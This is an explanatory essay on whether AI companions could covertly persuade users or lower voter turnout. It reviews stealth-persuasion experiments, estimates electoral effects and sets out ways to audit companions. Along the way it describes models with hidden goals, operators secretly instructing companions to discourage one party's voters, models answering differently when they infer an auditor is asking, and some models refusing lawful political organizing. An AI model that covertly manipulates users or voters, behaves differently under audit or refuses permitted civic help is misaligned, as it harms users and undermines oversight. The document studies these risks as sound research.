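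In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 used a version that argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. This version could bring up the subject only where it fitted, and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 used an unmodified version throughout. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified version, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued with them about basic income. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

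Velez and colleagues chose basic income, which should have been an easy subject for the chatbot because few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up whenever somebody mentions jobs or bills. AI companies have also shown an interest in the policy.

Even so, the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then put an economic news story in everyone's daily summary and added suggested topics about money to the home page. They estimate that without these changes, it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach the same share of people. By the end, 40% of the group had still never seen basic income mentioned, and it had come up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

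Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) in the intended direction, with a 95% range from zero to 0.069. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero. The open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

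An earlier test on the same service helps explain the gap. In July, the researchers told the chatbot to praise the effects of social media on mental health when talking to a random half of the participants, and to give the other half a balanced account. They then paid all the participants to discuss social media with it. The slant was as hidden as in the main experiment, but this time the subject was sure to come up.

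| What the chatbot did | How the subject came up | Effect on opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | Only when a conversation gave an opening | 0.034 SD |
| Praised social media covertly | Researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.17 SD |
| Argued openly about basic income once | The conversation was about nothing else | 0.36 SD |

The effect on views of social media had fallen to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to 0.03 SD by the end of September. So a hidden slant in an ordinary-looking chatbot can influence people's views for a few weeks after the conversation, if they discuss the subject with it.

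### Why it did so little

A shortage of openings is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who heard the arguments moved by 0.068 SD, less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. If a shortage of openings were the full explanation, the two groups should have moved about equally far. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded.

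The arguments were probably too slight. When the chatbot brought up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A couple of sentences in the middle of household budget advice are easy to overlook.

The effects may also have faded quickly. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the last week. This is only a hint, because the researchers didn't plan the comparison and people who talk about money the day before a survey may be unusual. But it suggests that repeated small remarks don't add up over months in the way a patient manipulator would hope. The weekly surveys also show no growth in the effect over time.

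Effects seemed larger among the heaviest users but, as with trust in the service, the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

People in the stealth group were 0.13 SD more likely than the comparison group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, 0.12 SD more likely to find it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small, but the chatbot had been restrained. A pushier one would have lost more goodwill, as Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, did in May 2025 when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

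Their suspicion didn't change how much they used the service, at least while the researchers were paying them. The stealth group sent about four fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, a difference well within chance, and reported as much trust in the service as everyone else. What people said about their future use is therefore the only sign that manipulation would drive customers away.

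Velez and colleagues did not measure whether anyone voted. The treatment ended five weeks before the midterm elections, and the only turnout figures are from earlier years. The participants were unusually reliable voters, since 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. Because the researchers recruited from the voter files, they could in principle look up who voted in 2026. With about 3,000 people, though, they would probably miss any difference smaller than four or five percentage points. There is also no obvious reason why an argument about basic income would keep someone from voting.

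### Influence that needs no political opening

Most of the ways a companion might demobilize people don't require it to talk about politics. It can take up a user's evening by discussing her novel, or keep her company by asking about her sister. Stealth persuasion was held back by a shortage of openings to discuss politics, but these methods would not be. Only 0.7% of the conversations on Velez and colleagues' service were about the midterm elections, but a conversation on any subject takes up the user's time.

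A companion can soothe someone's general mood whatever the subject. But it can ease her anger about the library only if she mentions the library, and people rarely bring up political subjects. On the experimental service, the war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Somebody who wanted to calm the other side's voters about a particular issue would have similarly few opportunities.

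The experiment neither supports nor rules out demobilization through mood, attention or company. One open conversation about basic income had a large effect, moving people by 0.36 SD, but the lack of openings helped keep that effect out of ordinary use. Mood, attention and company don't depend on such openings, but nobody has found that they have an effect of that size on turnout. The nearest estimates, from television and from losing contact with friends, are fractions of a percentage point for heavy users.

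An operator trying to keep people from voting can't decide who has a companion or how lonely they are, only how the companion behaves towards people who already use it. The month-long trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues compared different styles of AI behaviour and found no clear effect on people's social lives. So a hidden instruction to be more charming to one party's supporters would probably do little in the last month of a campaign.

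An AI companion might do more to lower turnout over several years, but a manipulator would have trouble using such a slow effect. Television's effect on turnout built up over years, whereas a campaign needs results by a certain date, and the people it targets may change loyalties in the meantime. Slow influences are therefore more plausible as unintended results of design than as deliberate tactics.

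The remaining method is what a companion says or doesn't say close to the vote. If the novelist mentions on polling day that she is exhausted, the companion can encourage her to stay home without either of them mentioning politics. People make remarks like hers far more often than they bring up basic income, and the effect of a reply at seven in the evening only has to last the three hours until polls close. But Velez and colleagues found that brief remarks hardly moved anyone, and "you deserve a quiet night" is a brief remark. They measured opinion, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be a poor guide to action, so only an experiment on turnout would settle the question. A deliberate attempt to keep people from voting would be hard to justify to an ethics board.

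The evidence that leaving out reminders to vote would lower turnout is stronger than the evidence for any kind of discouragement, because researchers have measured what reminders do. An operator could leave them out within a single day, without waiting for users to bring up voting. But the effect is small and limited to people who would forget or put off voting without a reminder.

Users would also be less likely to object. People in the stealth group grew a little wary of a chatbot that kept returning to basic income. They would be unlikely to feel manipulated by a companion that sympathized with them on a wet evening or didn't send a message, so the commercial penalty that Velez and colleagues expect for covert persuasion might not apply. Operators would face a greater risk from their own staff and records than from users. The public learned about "Do So" and the "Deterrence" audience from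 recordings, documents and data that reached journalists years after the election in both cases.

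## How large the effect on an election could be and how to measure it

No study appears to have measured turnout among people who use AI companions. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which people who used an election chatbot reported higher intentions to vote. Those intentions may overstate the effect on turnout, since Facebook's reminders changed what people said about voting about five times as much as they changed voting itself. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned test of VoteMate, an assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot. Few people would probably use VoteMate as a companion, so the test would not directly measure the effect of companions.

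A 2024 experiment by David Rand and colleagues, reported in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, comes closest to testing deliberate discouragement. In the experiment, 2,306 US citizens talked to a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers also told the chatbot to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other side's less likely. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That is a change in preference rather than turnout, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on actions.

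For now, then, the size of any effect on an election has to come from arithmetic.

### A worked estimate

In a hypothetical country with a million eligible voters, 60% of them vote. If 8% of eligible voters talked to a companion every week, and this made each of them 2 percentage points less likely to vote, those 80,000 users would cast 1,600 fewer votes. Turnout would fall by 0.16 points, to 59.84%.

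Researchers have measured only the 8%, the share of UK adults who turn to AI for company or support at least weekly. The 60% turnout is a round number typical of national elections. The 2-point drop is an assumption, and it means that one in 30 users who would have voted stays at home.

Losing 1,600 votes changes the margin only if one party loses more of them than the other. If 60% of the lost votes would have gone to one party and 40% to the other, the first party loses 960 votes and the second 640, so the margin moves by 320 votes, or about 0.05% of the votes cast.

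Suppose that one operator controls every companion in the country and deliberately discourages only one party's supporters, who make up half of all users. This would affect 40,000 people, and their party would lose 800 votes, which would move the margin by about 0.13 points. An operator with a quarter of the market would move the margin by only 0.03 points.

The general formula is

change in margin = s × d × |2q − 1| / (T − s × d)

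Here s is the share of the electorate that the companion affects, d is the drop in those voters' chance of voting, q is the share of the lost votes that one party would have received, and T is turnout without companions. In the first example, the formula gives 0.08 × 0.02 × 0.2 / 0.5984, or 0.05%. For the deliberate attempt, s is 0.04 and q is 1.

### Changing the inputs

A two-point drop in the chance of voting is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary user. For a heavy user, losing contact with people who would have asked about the election might lower that chance by a quarter of a percentage point. Ten years of paying less attention to politics might lower it by another 0.7 points in a midterm, or 0.2 in a presidential election. Together these effects come to at most about one point, and each estimate rests on its own assumptions. The companion's soothing might add to the drop,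 but nobody has measured its effect on voting.

Turnout drops nine points after the death of a husband or wife. That figure can serve as an upper limit on how much AI companions reduce turnout for the average user, though the effect on a few people might be larger.

| Scenario, per million eligible voters | Votes lost | Change in margin, 60–40 split | Change in margin, one side only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
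| 4% use a companion daily, 1-point drop | 400 | 0.01 points | 0.03 points |
| 8% weekly, 2-point drop | 1,600 | 0.05 points | 0.13 points |
| 20% weekly, 2-point drop | 4,000 | 0.13 points | 0.33 points |
| 8% weekly, 9-point drop (the ceiling) | 7,200 | 0.24 points | 0.60 points |

The 4% is the measured share of UK adults who use AI this way every day. The 20% is a guess about a future in which the whole electorate uses chatbots for emotional support as much as Americans under 30 do now.

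All four scenarios also assume that companions lower turnout. If most companions reminded their users to vote, they could easily raise it.

Whether effects of this size could change a result depends on how close the election is. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, or 0.009 percentage points. Even the smallest effect in the table could have reversed that result. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points. Reversing that result would have required companions to reach the ceiling, or a fifth of the electorate to use companions that discouraged only one side. Very few elections are as close as Florida's, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will be.

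The number of lost votes is tiny in a council election. A ward with 3,000 eligible voters would have 240 weekly users, and a 2-point drop in their turnout would mean about five fewer votes. If those votes would have split 60–40, the margin would change by one vote.

### Why sceptics expect very little

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that people have overestimated the effect of generative AI on elections. Voters have loyalties, often formed early in life, and their income, education and social ties affect whether they take part. A message on a screen has little effect compared with these influences. In one experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and turnout did not change. The damage that many people predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen either.

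Simon and Altay think that deep attachment to an AI companion is still unusual and that users remain aware it is artificial. Their best argument is that people seldom change their political views to match a spouse's, so it would be odd if an AI had more influence.

This is a good argument about persuasion, but it fails for turnout. Married people may hardly change each other's opinions, but they do a lot to get each other to vote, as the drop in voting after a spouse's death shows. Simon and Altay themselves list social networks and conversations with peers among the influences on whether people take part, and an AI companion might displace both.

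Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the main obstacle to persuasion by chatbots is getting people's attention. He accepts that chatbots persuade people who talk to them, and calls this the "easy" part. Research by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, which Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, supports him. They estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods still scale better. But users of AI companions already come back on their own, and one way a companion might lower turnout is by taking up their attention.

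Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that chatbots beat expert campaigners in experiments, yet nobody can find this effect outside them. This is a fair challenge to predictions of large effects but a weak argument against small ones, because turnout often changes by several percentage points between elections for other reasons, so a fall of 0.16 points would go unnoticed.

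The sceptics are most convincing on priorities. Simon and Altay worry that attention to AI distracts from disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. If officials wrongly removed 1% of eligible voters from the register, the imaginary country would lose about 6,000 votes, nearly four times as many as in the 2-point example.

Voting is partly a habit, so a small loss of votes now can lead to more losses later. The added loss would be small if one in ten of the people who stay at home because of a companion also skipped the next election as a result. The 1,600 lost votes would then lead to another 160. Habit matters more for young people who have never voted, because a companion could keep some of them from ever starting. Their votes would be missing from every later election, and a trial that recruited only experienced voters would not detect this loss.

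### What a trial would need

Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning eligible voters either to use a companion for several months or to carry on as usual, as the comparison group in the French trial did, and then looking up who voted.

Most long studies lose participants along the way. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 19% did not answer the final survey. Researchers who recruit from a voter file can find official turnout records for nearly every participant, including those who stopped replying. They also don't have to ask anyone about voting, which might itself remind people to vote. They could ask a random subset of participants how often they ate alone or saw friends.

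The difficulty is size. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is turnout and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. At 60% turnout, 2p(1 − p) is 0.48. For a difference of 2 points, n = 0.48 × 7.84 / 0.0004, or about 9,400 people in each group. Because d is squared, halving the difference multiplies the number by four.

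These figures assume full compliance, meaning that everyone assigned a companion uses it and nobody in the other group uses one. If 60% of the first group use one and 10% of the second group use one anyway, the assignment changes the behaviour of only half the participants. That halves the difference between the groups and quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect on each user | People per group, full compliance | People per group, half compliance |
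| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points | 1,050 | 4,200 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 37,600 |
| 1 point | 37,600 | 150,500 |
| 0.5 points | 150,500 | 602,000 |

A trial with 1,000 people in each group, which would be large for companion research, could therefore detect only a drop of about 6 points or more. Six points is two-thirds of the effect of losing a spouse.

Researchers can realistically expect about half of participants to comply with their assignment. Velez and colleagues controlled what their chatbot tried to say, yet assignment raised the share of people who heard its argument by only 51 percentage points. Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the difference in turnout between the groups by the difference in use. If turnout differs by 1 point and use by 50 points, the estimate is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2 points. But the division also doubles the margin of error, so it doesn't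 help a trial that is too small. The estimate is also valid only if assignment affects turnout solely through the companion, which would be false if, say, one group got more letters from a university about taking part in research.

Testing for differential demobilization is harder still, because researchers have to estimate the effect on each party's supporters separately, each from half the sample, and then compare the two. Detecting a 2-point difference between the effects takes about 37,600 people per group, even with full compliance. Aggarwal and colleagues had almost two million voters and could only just detect a gap between the two sides.

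Two choices would reduce the number of people the trial needs. The first is to adjust for past voting, which predicts future voting well. If past voting and age explained 30% of the variation in who votes, which is an assumption, the trial would need 30% fewer people. The second is to run the trial in a low-turnout election. At 20% turnout, a trial with 6,300 people per group could detect a 2-point difference, and the effect is probably larger in such elections because fewer campaigns are reminding people to vote.

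### Who could run it

University researchers would struggle to find enough participants. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters and ended up with 3,160 in the experiment, or about one for every 1,570 invited. At that rate, a trial with 18,800 people would take almost 30 million invitations, but the three states they recruited from have only 12.1 million registrants with a usable email address.

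The people who accepted were unusually reliable voters, so a turnout trial should recruit irregular voters, whose behaviour a companion is more likely to change.

Money is less of an obstacle. At the $4 a week that Velez and colleagues paid, paying 9,400 people for six months would cost just under $1 million, not counting surveys and staff.

A company with millions of users could run a much larger trial, as Facebook did with its voting reminders. It could, for example, randomly vary whether the companion suggests seeing a friend when a user says she is lonely. Paying a random half of existing users to stop for six months would come closer to testing how having a companion at all affects turnout. However, it would measure the effect of losing a companion, and some people would find the loss upsetting.

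The television studies did not need to recruit participants because they compared towns that got a signal earlier with towns that got it later. Researchers will rarely be able to do the same with AI companions, because an app usually becomes available to a whole country on the same day.

The study would need to last at least six months, because friendships rarely lapse within two weeks. If the researchers recruited participants from a voter file, they could check at very little cost whether the same people voted in each later election. That would show whether missing one election makes people more likely to miss others, and whether an effect takes years to appear, as television's did.

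Finding no difference would still be useful. With 9,400 people in each group and full compliance, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so an estimate of zero would rule out both the 2-point drop in the worked example and the far larger ceiling. It would not rule out a half-point drop, which may be closer to the true effect.

### Ethical limits

A trial could harm its participants. Daily personal conversations with an AI left people worse off in the French trial, so researchers could not honestly tell volunteers that six months of them is harmless. They would have to exclude people in crisis, watch for others who deteriorate and let anyone stop without losing their pay. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them immediately to unsafe conversations, and a trial of emotional companionship would need one even more. Reading such conversations also intrudes on participants'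 privacy, particularly when the researchers know each person's name and voting history. To limit this, one team could hold the conversations and another the voting records, linked only by a code.

Fully explaining a turnout trial to participants when asking for their consent could spoil the experiment. A woman who knows that researchers suspect her companion of keeping her from voting may vote to prove them wrong. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and two university review boards judged the study exempt from full review. Researchers running a turnout trial could tell participants that it concerns how companions affect everyday life, including civic life, and that they will consult public records. They should explain the rest after the election.

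The trial could also affect the election. If 9,400 people become 2 percentage points less likely to vote, about 188 fewer people will vote. Spread over several states, those lost votes would almost certainly not change any result, but 188 votes in one district could decide a council seat. Researchers should limit the number of participants in each district and leave out districts where a contest looks close.

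A trial in which a companion discourages voting is much harder to defend than one in which it encourages voting. Rand and colleagues did something similar, but their participants had a single conversation with a chatbot they had no reason to trust, and each candidate had a version of the chatbot arguing for them. Using a companion that someone has confided in for months would betray that person, even if no seats changed hands. Researchers can learn much of what matters by randomly assigning some users to get a reminder to vote and others to get the companion's usual service. The difference in turnout shows how many votes an operator could remove by switching off an established reminder.

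## How to audit a companion that says nothing false

A trial that counts votes needs thousands of volunteers and an election. An audit is quicker because it examines the companion's behavior rather than its users'. But the most familiar kind, which checks whether a chatbot's statements are true, would find nothing wrong with a companion that demobilizes people by comforting them.

Suppose that over six months the woman near the library complains to her companion nine times about the council and nine times about her job. When she is angry with her manager, it usually asks what she would like to say to him. When she is angry with the council, it agrees that this is infuriating and soon asks about her sister. It suggests something she could do in six of the conversations about her job, but in only one about the council. Every reply is kind and accurate, so a fact-checker could read all 18 conversations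 without finding an error, and no single reply would look odd.

This pattern doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Nine conversations are very few, and talking to a manager may simply be more useful than writing to a council. An auditor should look for a difference that is too regular to be chance and that the user's requests and circumstances don't explain. Several comparisons could reveal one:

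- complaints about politics and complaints about private life, to see whether the companion discourages political action in particular
- supporters of different parties, to see whether it could cause differential demobilization
- an old version and a new one, to see whether an update changed its behaviour
- the first week and the sixth month, to see whether it behaves differently once the user trusts it

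### Manipulation without a false belief

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion openly gives you reasons and coercion leaves you no acceptable alternative, but in both cases you know what is going on. Lying is one way to influence someone without their noticing, but true facts and feelings work too.

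In one example, you worry about your weight but plan to spend the evening drinking. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. The articles are true, and you agree that you shouldn't drink, but your friends have still manipulated you, because they secretly steered a decision you thought was your own. If they had openly waved a martini at you to get you to drink, that would have been temptation rather than manipulation.

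On this definition, influence is manipulation only if somebody means it to be hidden. A companion that accidentally keeps people at home by comforting them is not manipulating them, but the same words are manipulation if an operator has secretly told it to keep them there. So an auditor can't tell the two cases apart by reading the replies.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too hard to define, since nobody knows everything that influences her. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions about why they are shown things. Smokers assume that the pictures on cigarette packets are meant to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them, smokers would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, a user assumes that her companion sympathizes to make her feel better.

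An attempt also has to succeed to count as manipulation, and success is hard to prove. Susser and colleagues therefore suggest examining manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate someone. These are hidden, exploit a weakness and are usually aimed at particular people. A secret instruction to soothe one party's lonely supporters on polling day has all three features, and an auditor who found it wouldn't need to show that anyone had stayed at home.

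### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Companies can also unintentionally build systems that manipulate people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging such systems by their incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An auditor could apply these criteria to a companion that comforts a user until she no longer wants to join a protest.

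A companion has an incentive to keep a user home from a protest if doing so would have increased its reward in training. It has this incentive if the company trains it to maximize the time people spend with it and the user can't chat while she is protesting. If the company instead trains it on users' ratings of single replies, its reward depends on how pleased she is with each reply, not on whether she goes to the protest. It may still talk her out of going, because people like being comforted or because it learned from human writing to calm people down.

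*Intent.* Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system behaves as though it were planning for a particular result, which doesn't require it to have a mind. One way to test for this is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether its behavior changes. An auditor could tell one copy of the companion that the user will be at a protest and unreachable all Saturday, and another that she will keep chatting from the protest. If only the first copy discourages her from going, it seems to be protecting its time with her.

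*Covertness.* The user knows the companion is comforting her, and may have asked it to. She probably doesn't know that the comfort makes her less likely to protest. Asking her about it is unreliable, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The user may be better off for a calm Saturday, but her absence hurts the people who need the library. A test that looks only for harm to the user would miss their loss.

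A companion trained only on people's ratings would probably not count as manipulative under a strict version of these tests, even if it kept many people out of politics. One trained to keep people talking is more likely to count. An auditor therefore needs to know what the company rewarded in training.

### Sending the same message with one thing changed

In the simplest audit, the auditor sends a companion two messages that differ in only one detail. The auditor repeats this with many pairs, then sorts the replies without knowing which message each one answers.

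In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether ten AI models would help citizens with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote 216 requests of about 55 words each. Some asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help organizing people, and the user supported the government in some and opposed it in others. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, differing only in the city names and the word for the government.

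Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request was about China. Whether a request involved organizing people affected refusals more than whether it supported the government, and the models were more likely to refuse to help organize even peaceful pro-government rallies. So a model can treat collective action differently from opinion, and auditors can detect this with paired messages.

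Liu and colleagues also found that the models more often deflected requests written in Chinese instead of refusing them. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these deflections. It would also miss most of what a demobilizing companion might do, since changing the subject is a form of deflection.

Comparing different companies' models works less well. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But that difference could easily have arisen by chance, and it vanished when the researchers left out two of the four American models. Comparing a model with itself avoids this problem.

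To audit a companion, someone could send it an angry message about a council meeting at half past seven and the same message about a school meeting at half past seven. The same method works for comparing two versions of a companion. Suppose that the old version suggests some action in 30% of its replies to civic complaints, and the new one in 24%. The number of replies needed from each version is

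n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.0036, or about 855 replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A computer can collect these in an afternoon.

The 855 replies should answer 855 different complaints. If the auditor writes only 43 complaints and sends each one 20 times, replies to the same complaint will resemble each other, so each reply will add less information. If the correlation between replies to the same complaint is 0.1, the auditor will need 1 + (19 × 0.1) = 2.9 times as many replies, or about 2,480.

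### The companion may know who is asking

A paired test also has to resemble ordinary use. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six leading models political survey questions, changing only what the person asking said about themselves. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time when the person said nothing about themselves, but only 14% to 43% of the time when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican.

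When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably asking the questions, 94% of the answers named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often because the questions were multiple-choice. An auditor who opens a new account and asks about politics may therefore learn mainly how the companion responds to auditors.

One solution is to use messages that real people wrote. Before their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues reran participants' earlier conversations under the persuasive instructions to see how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. An auditor could run old conversations through two versions of a companion, if the users agreed. But this works well only for the next reply. If that reply differs from the original, the user might have answered it differently, and the rest of the old conversation would no longer fit.

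### Counting what is missing

To count omissions, an auditor first has to decide what a good reply would have contained. In medicine, experts can often agree on this. For *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) worked with three mental health professionals to list what an AI assistant should do after a user has had a crisis. They then tested an assistant with memory in 14,256 simulated relationships based on chat histories donated by 22 people. Each relationship lasted 60 sessions, and the researchers inserted a crisis halfway through most of the relationships.

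The assistant said something clearly unhelpful in only 1.8% of the sessions they assessed. But it often left out everything the professionals expected:

| Type of crisis | Support missing if the user never mentioned the crisis again | Support missing if the user brought it up again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |

The most common omissions were failing to follow up and to plan next steps. A check for harmful statements would have passed nearly all of these sessions. Civic equivalents include never asking how a council meeting went and never helping a user plan to attend one.

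Min and colleagues also compared sessions after a crisis with calm stretches of the same relationship. About 7% of the assistant's advice after a crisis came too early for the user's state of mind, compared with 2% in the calm stretches, which suggests that the crisis caused some of the bad timing. Civic advice can come too early or too late. A user in tears may not want to hear about a meeting yet, but she needs to hear about it in time to attend.

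The assistant also gave advice less often to simulated users who wrote in an upset tone (65% of replies) than to others (69% to 73%). If one party's supporters are angrier after losing an election, a companion might therefore give them fewer suggestions even if its replies don't depend on how they vote. An auditor should compare supporters of different parties who write in the same tone, to see whether their politics affects the replies. She should also report the unadjusted difference, because that is what users experience.

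Softening people's political statements is a subtler kind of omission. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three leading models short statements of German and Dutch parties' positions and asked them to explain where the parties stood. A panel of other models answered yes-or-no questions about each explanation, such as whether it had softened the party's language. The three models scored between 87% and 92% overall for Germany, but repeatedly toned down what the parties had said. A high average can therefore hide the softening that an auditor of companions is looking for.

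Peters and colleagues also had the panel record only whether a reply did a particular thing, and used a separate rule to decide whether that was a fault. This would work well for companions, because people who disagree about how often a companion should mention a council meeting can still agree on how often it does. However, Peters and colleagues tested single replies, and a companion's omissions may be noticeable only over months.

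### Simulating a long relationship

Few people will hand over months of private conversations, so researchers often have another AI play the user. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 432 relationships of 30 days each, using six models as companions. The simulated users ranged from small children to 29-year-olds. A judging system rated the companion's behaviour each day from 0 (least safe) to 4 (safest).

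The two lowest of the 24 scores were both for users aged 19 to 29. Companions scored 1.92 for promoting users' independence and 2.06 for helping them connect with other people. One would expect these weaknesses in a companion that causes social substitution, but the scores measure the companions' replies, not changes in users' friendships.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests make companions look too safe, and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 turns. Long tests may well be necessary, but the measure they cite as evidence doesn't show that companions get worse. By day 30, about 47% of the relationships had an average score at least as high as their day-one score, which is roughly what chance would produce. If a companion's behaviour never changed and its daily scores merely varied, its average would end up below its first score about half the time.

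The simulated user can also change for reasons unrelated to the companion. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) warns that over a long simulation, an AI playing a patient may drift towards the agreeable manner of the underlying model. If a simulated protester calms down over three months, an auditor might blame the companion for a change that would have happened anyway. Min and colleagues reduced this risk by scripting the crisis and some of the later conversations about it. An auditor could likewise script a new complaint about the council every few weeks.

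Simulated users can be realistic in other ways. When Min and colleagues mixed real and simulated messages, reviewers judged that 88% of each kind fit the person's profile. But a simulated user whose messages fit a profile may still not react to a companion as a lonely person would. *CompanionSim* (2026), another simulation project, concludes that researchers must use simulated conversations alongside real ones, which remain hard to get.

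### Reading the instructions and the training goals

A secret instruction to discourage one party's supporters would be the clearest evidence an auditor could find. But an instruction that doesn't mention politics can also discourage them, because a model may find its own way to reach a goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden goals steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. An instruction to keep people talking in the evening, for example, might keep some of them from attending political meetings.

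The auditor also needs to know what the company rewarded in training, and over what period. Carroll and colleagues note that a system rewarded for long-term results has more opportunities to change its users. Making users dependent on a companion might increase its reward if it is trained to keep subscribers for a year, but not if it is rewarded for single replies.

Asking the companion what it is trying to do is no substitute for an audit. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which audits what companions say about themselves, checks their claims with users and against how the system works.

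A company could also revise the training goal so that the companion loses reward for changing its users, but it is hard to decide what should count as a change. Suppose a user's anger is 8 out of 10 when she starts talking and 4 when she stops. Penalizing any change from the start would count all four points against the companion. But anger fades by itself, and if hers would have fallen to 6 without the conversation, the companion is responsible for only two of those points.

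Carroll and colleagues describe methods that try to estimate such natural changes, but note that someone has to decide what "without the system" means. Her anger might have fallen to 6 if she had spent the evening alone, or stayed at 8 if she had phoned the neighbour who was going to the meeting.

Penalizing a companion for calming people would also stop it from doing much of what they want it for. A narrower approach would be to train it as though nothing it said could affect whether a user went to a political meeting. It could then comfort the user, but training would not reward it for keeping her at home. This would deal with a companion that had learned to protect its time with her, but ordinary comfort could still keep her at home by accident.

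### Tests of manipulation on real people

The largest published evaluation of AI manipulation is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For about half of these participants, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

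In the policy discussions, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked the model to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed people's beliefs and their willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did. But the version asked to manipulate was not measurably more effective, even though it did so more than three times as often. People who encountered appeals to guilt or fear were, if anything, less likely to act in line with the model's hidden goal, although this is only a correlation.

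A companion that kept people from voting could do very well on this test. The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. Telling a user "You deserve a quiet night" uses none of them, and neither does failing to mention a meeting. An evaluation of companions would need a different list of tactics, such as changing the subject after a civic complaint or praising a decision to stay at home.

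The audit would also need its own participants. Akbulut and colleagues found that results for one topic didn't predict results for another, and that people in India usually responded differently from people in the UK and the US. They didn't test companionship, which they name as a topic for future work.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether a chatbot leaves people well informed, but a companion could pass such a test and still make its users less politically active.

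### What an auditor still can't know

People don't agree on how often a companion should suggest political action. If an old version does so in 30% of replies to civic complaints and a new version does so in 24%, the new one might be too passive, or the old one might have been a nuisance. Suggesting action every time would be unbearable, and many people would object to a company pushing its users into politics at all.

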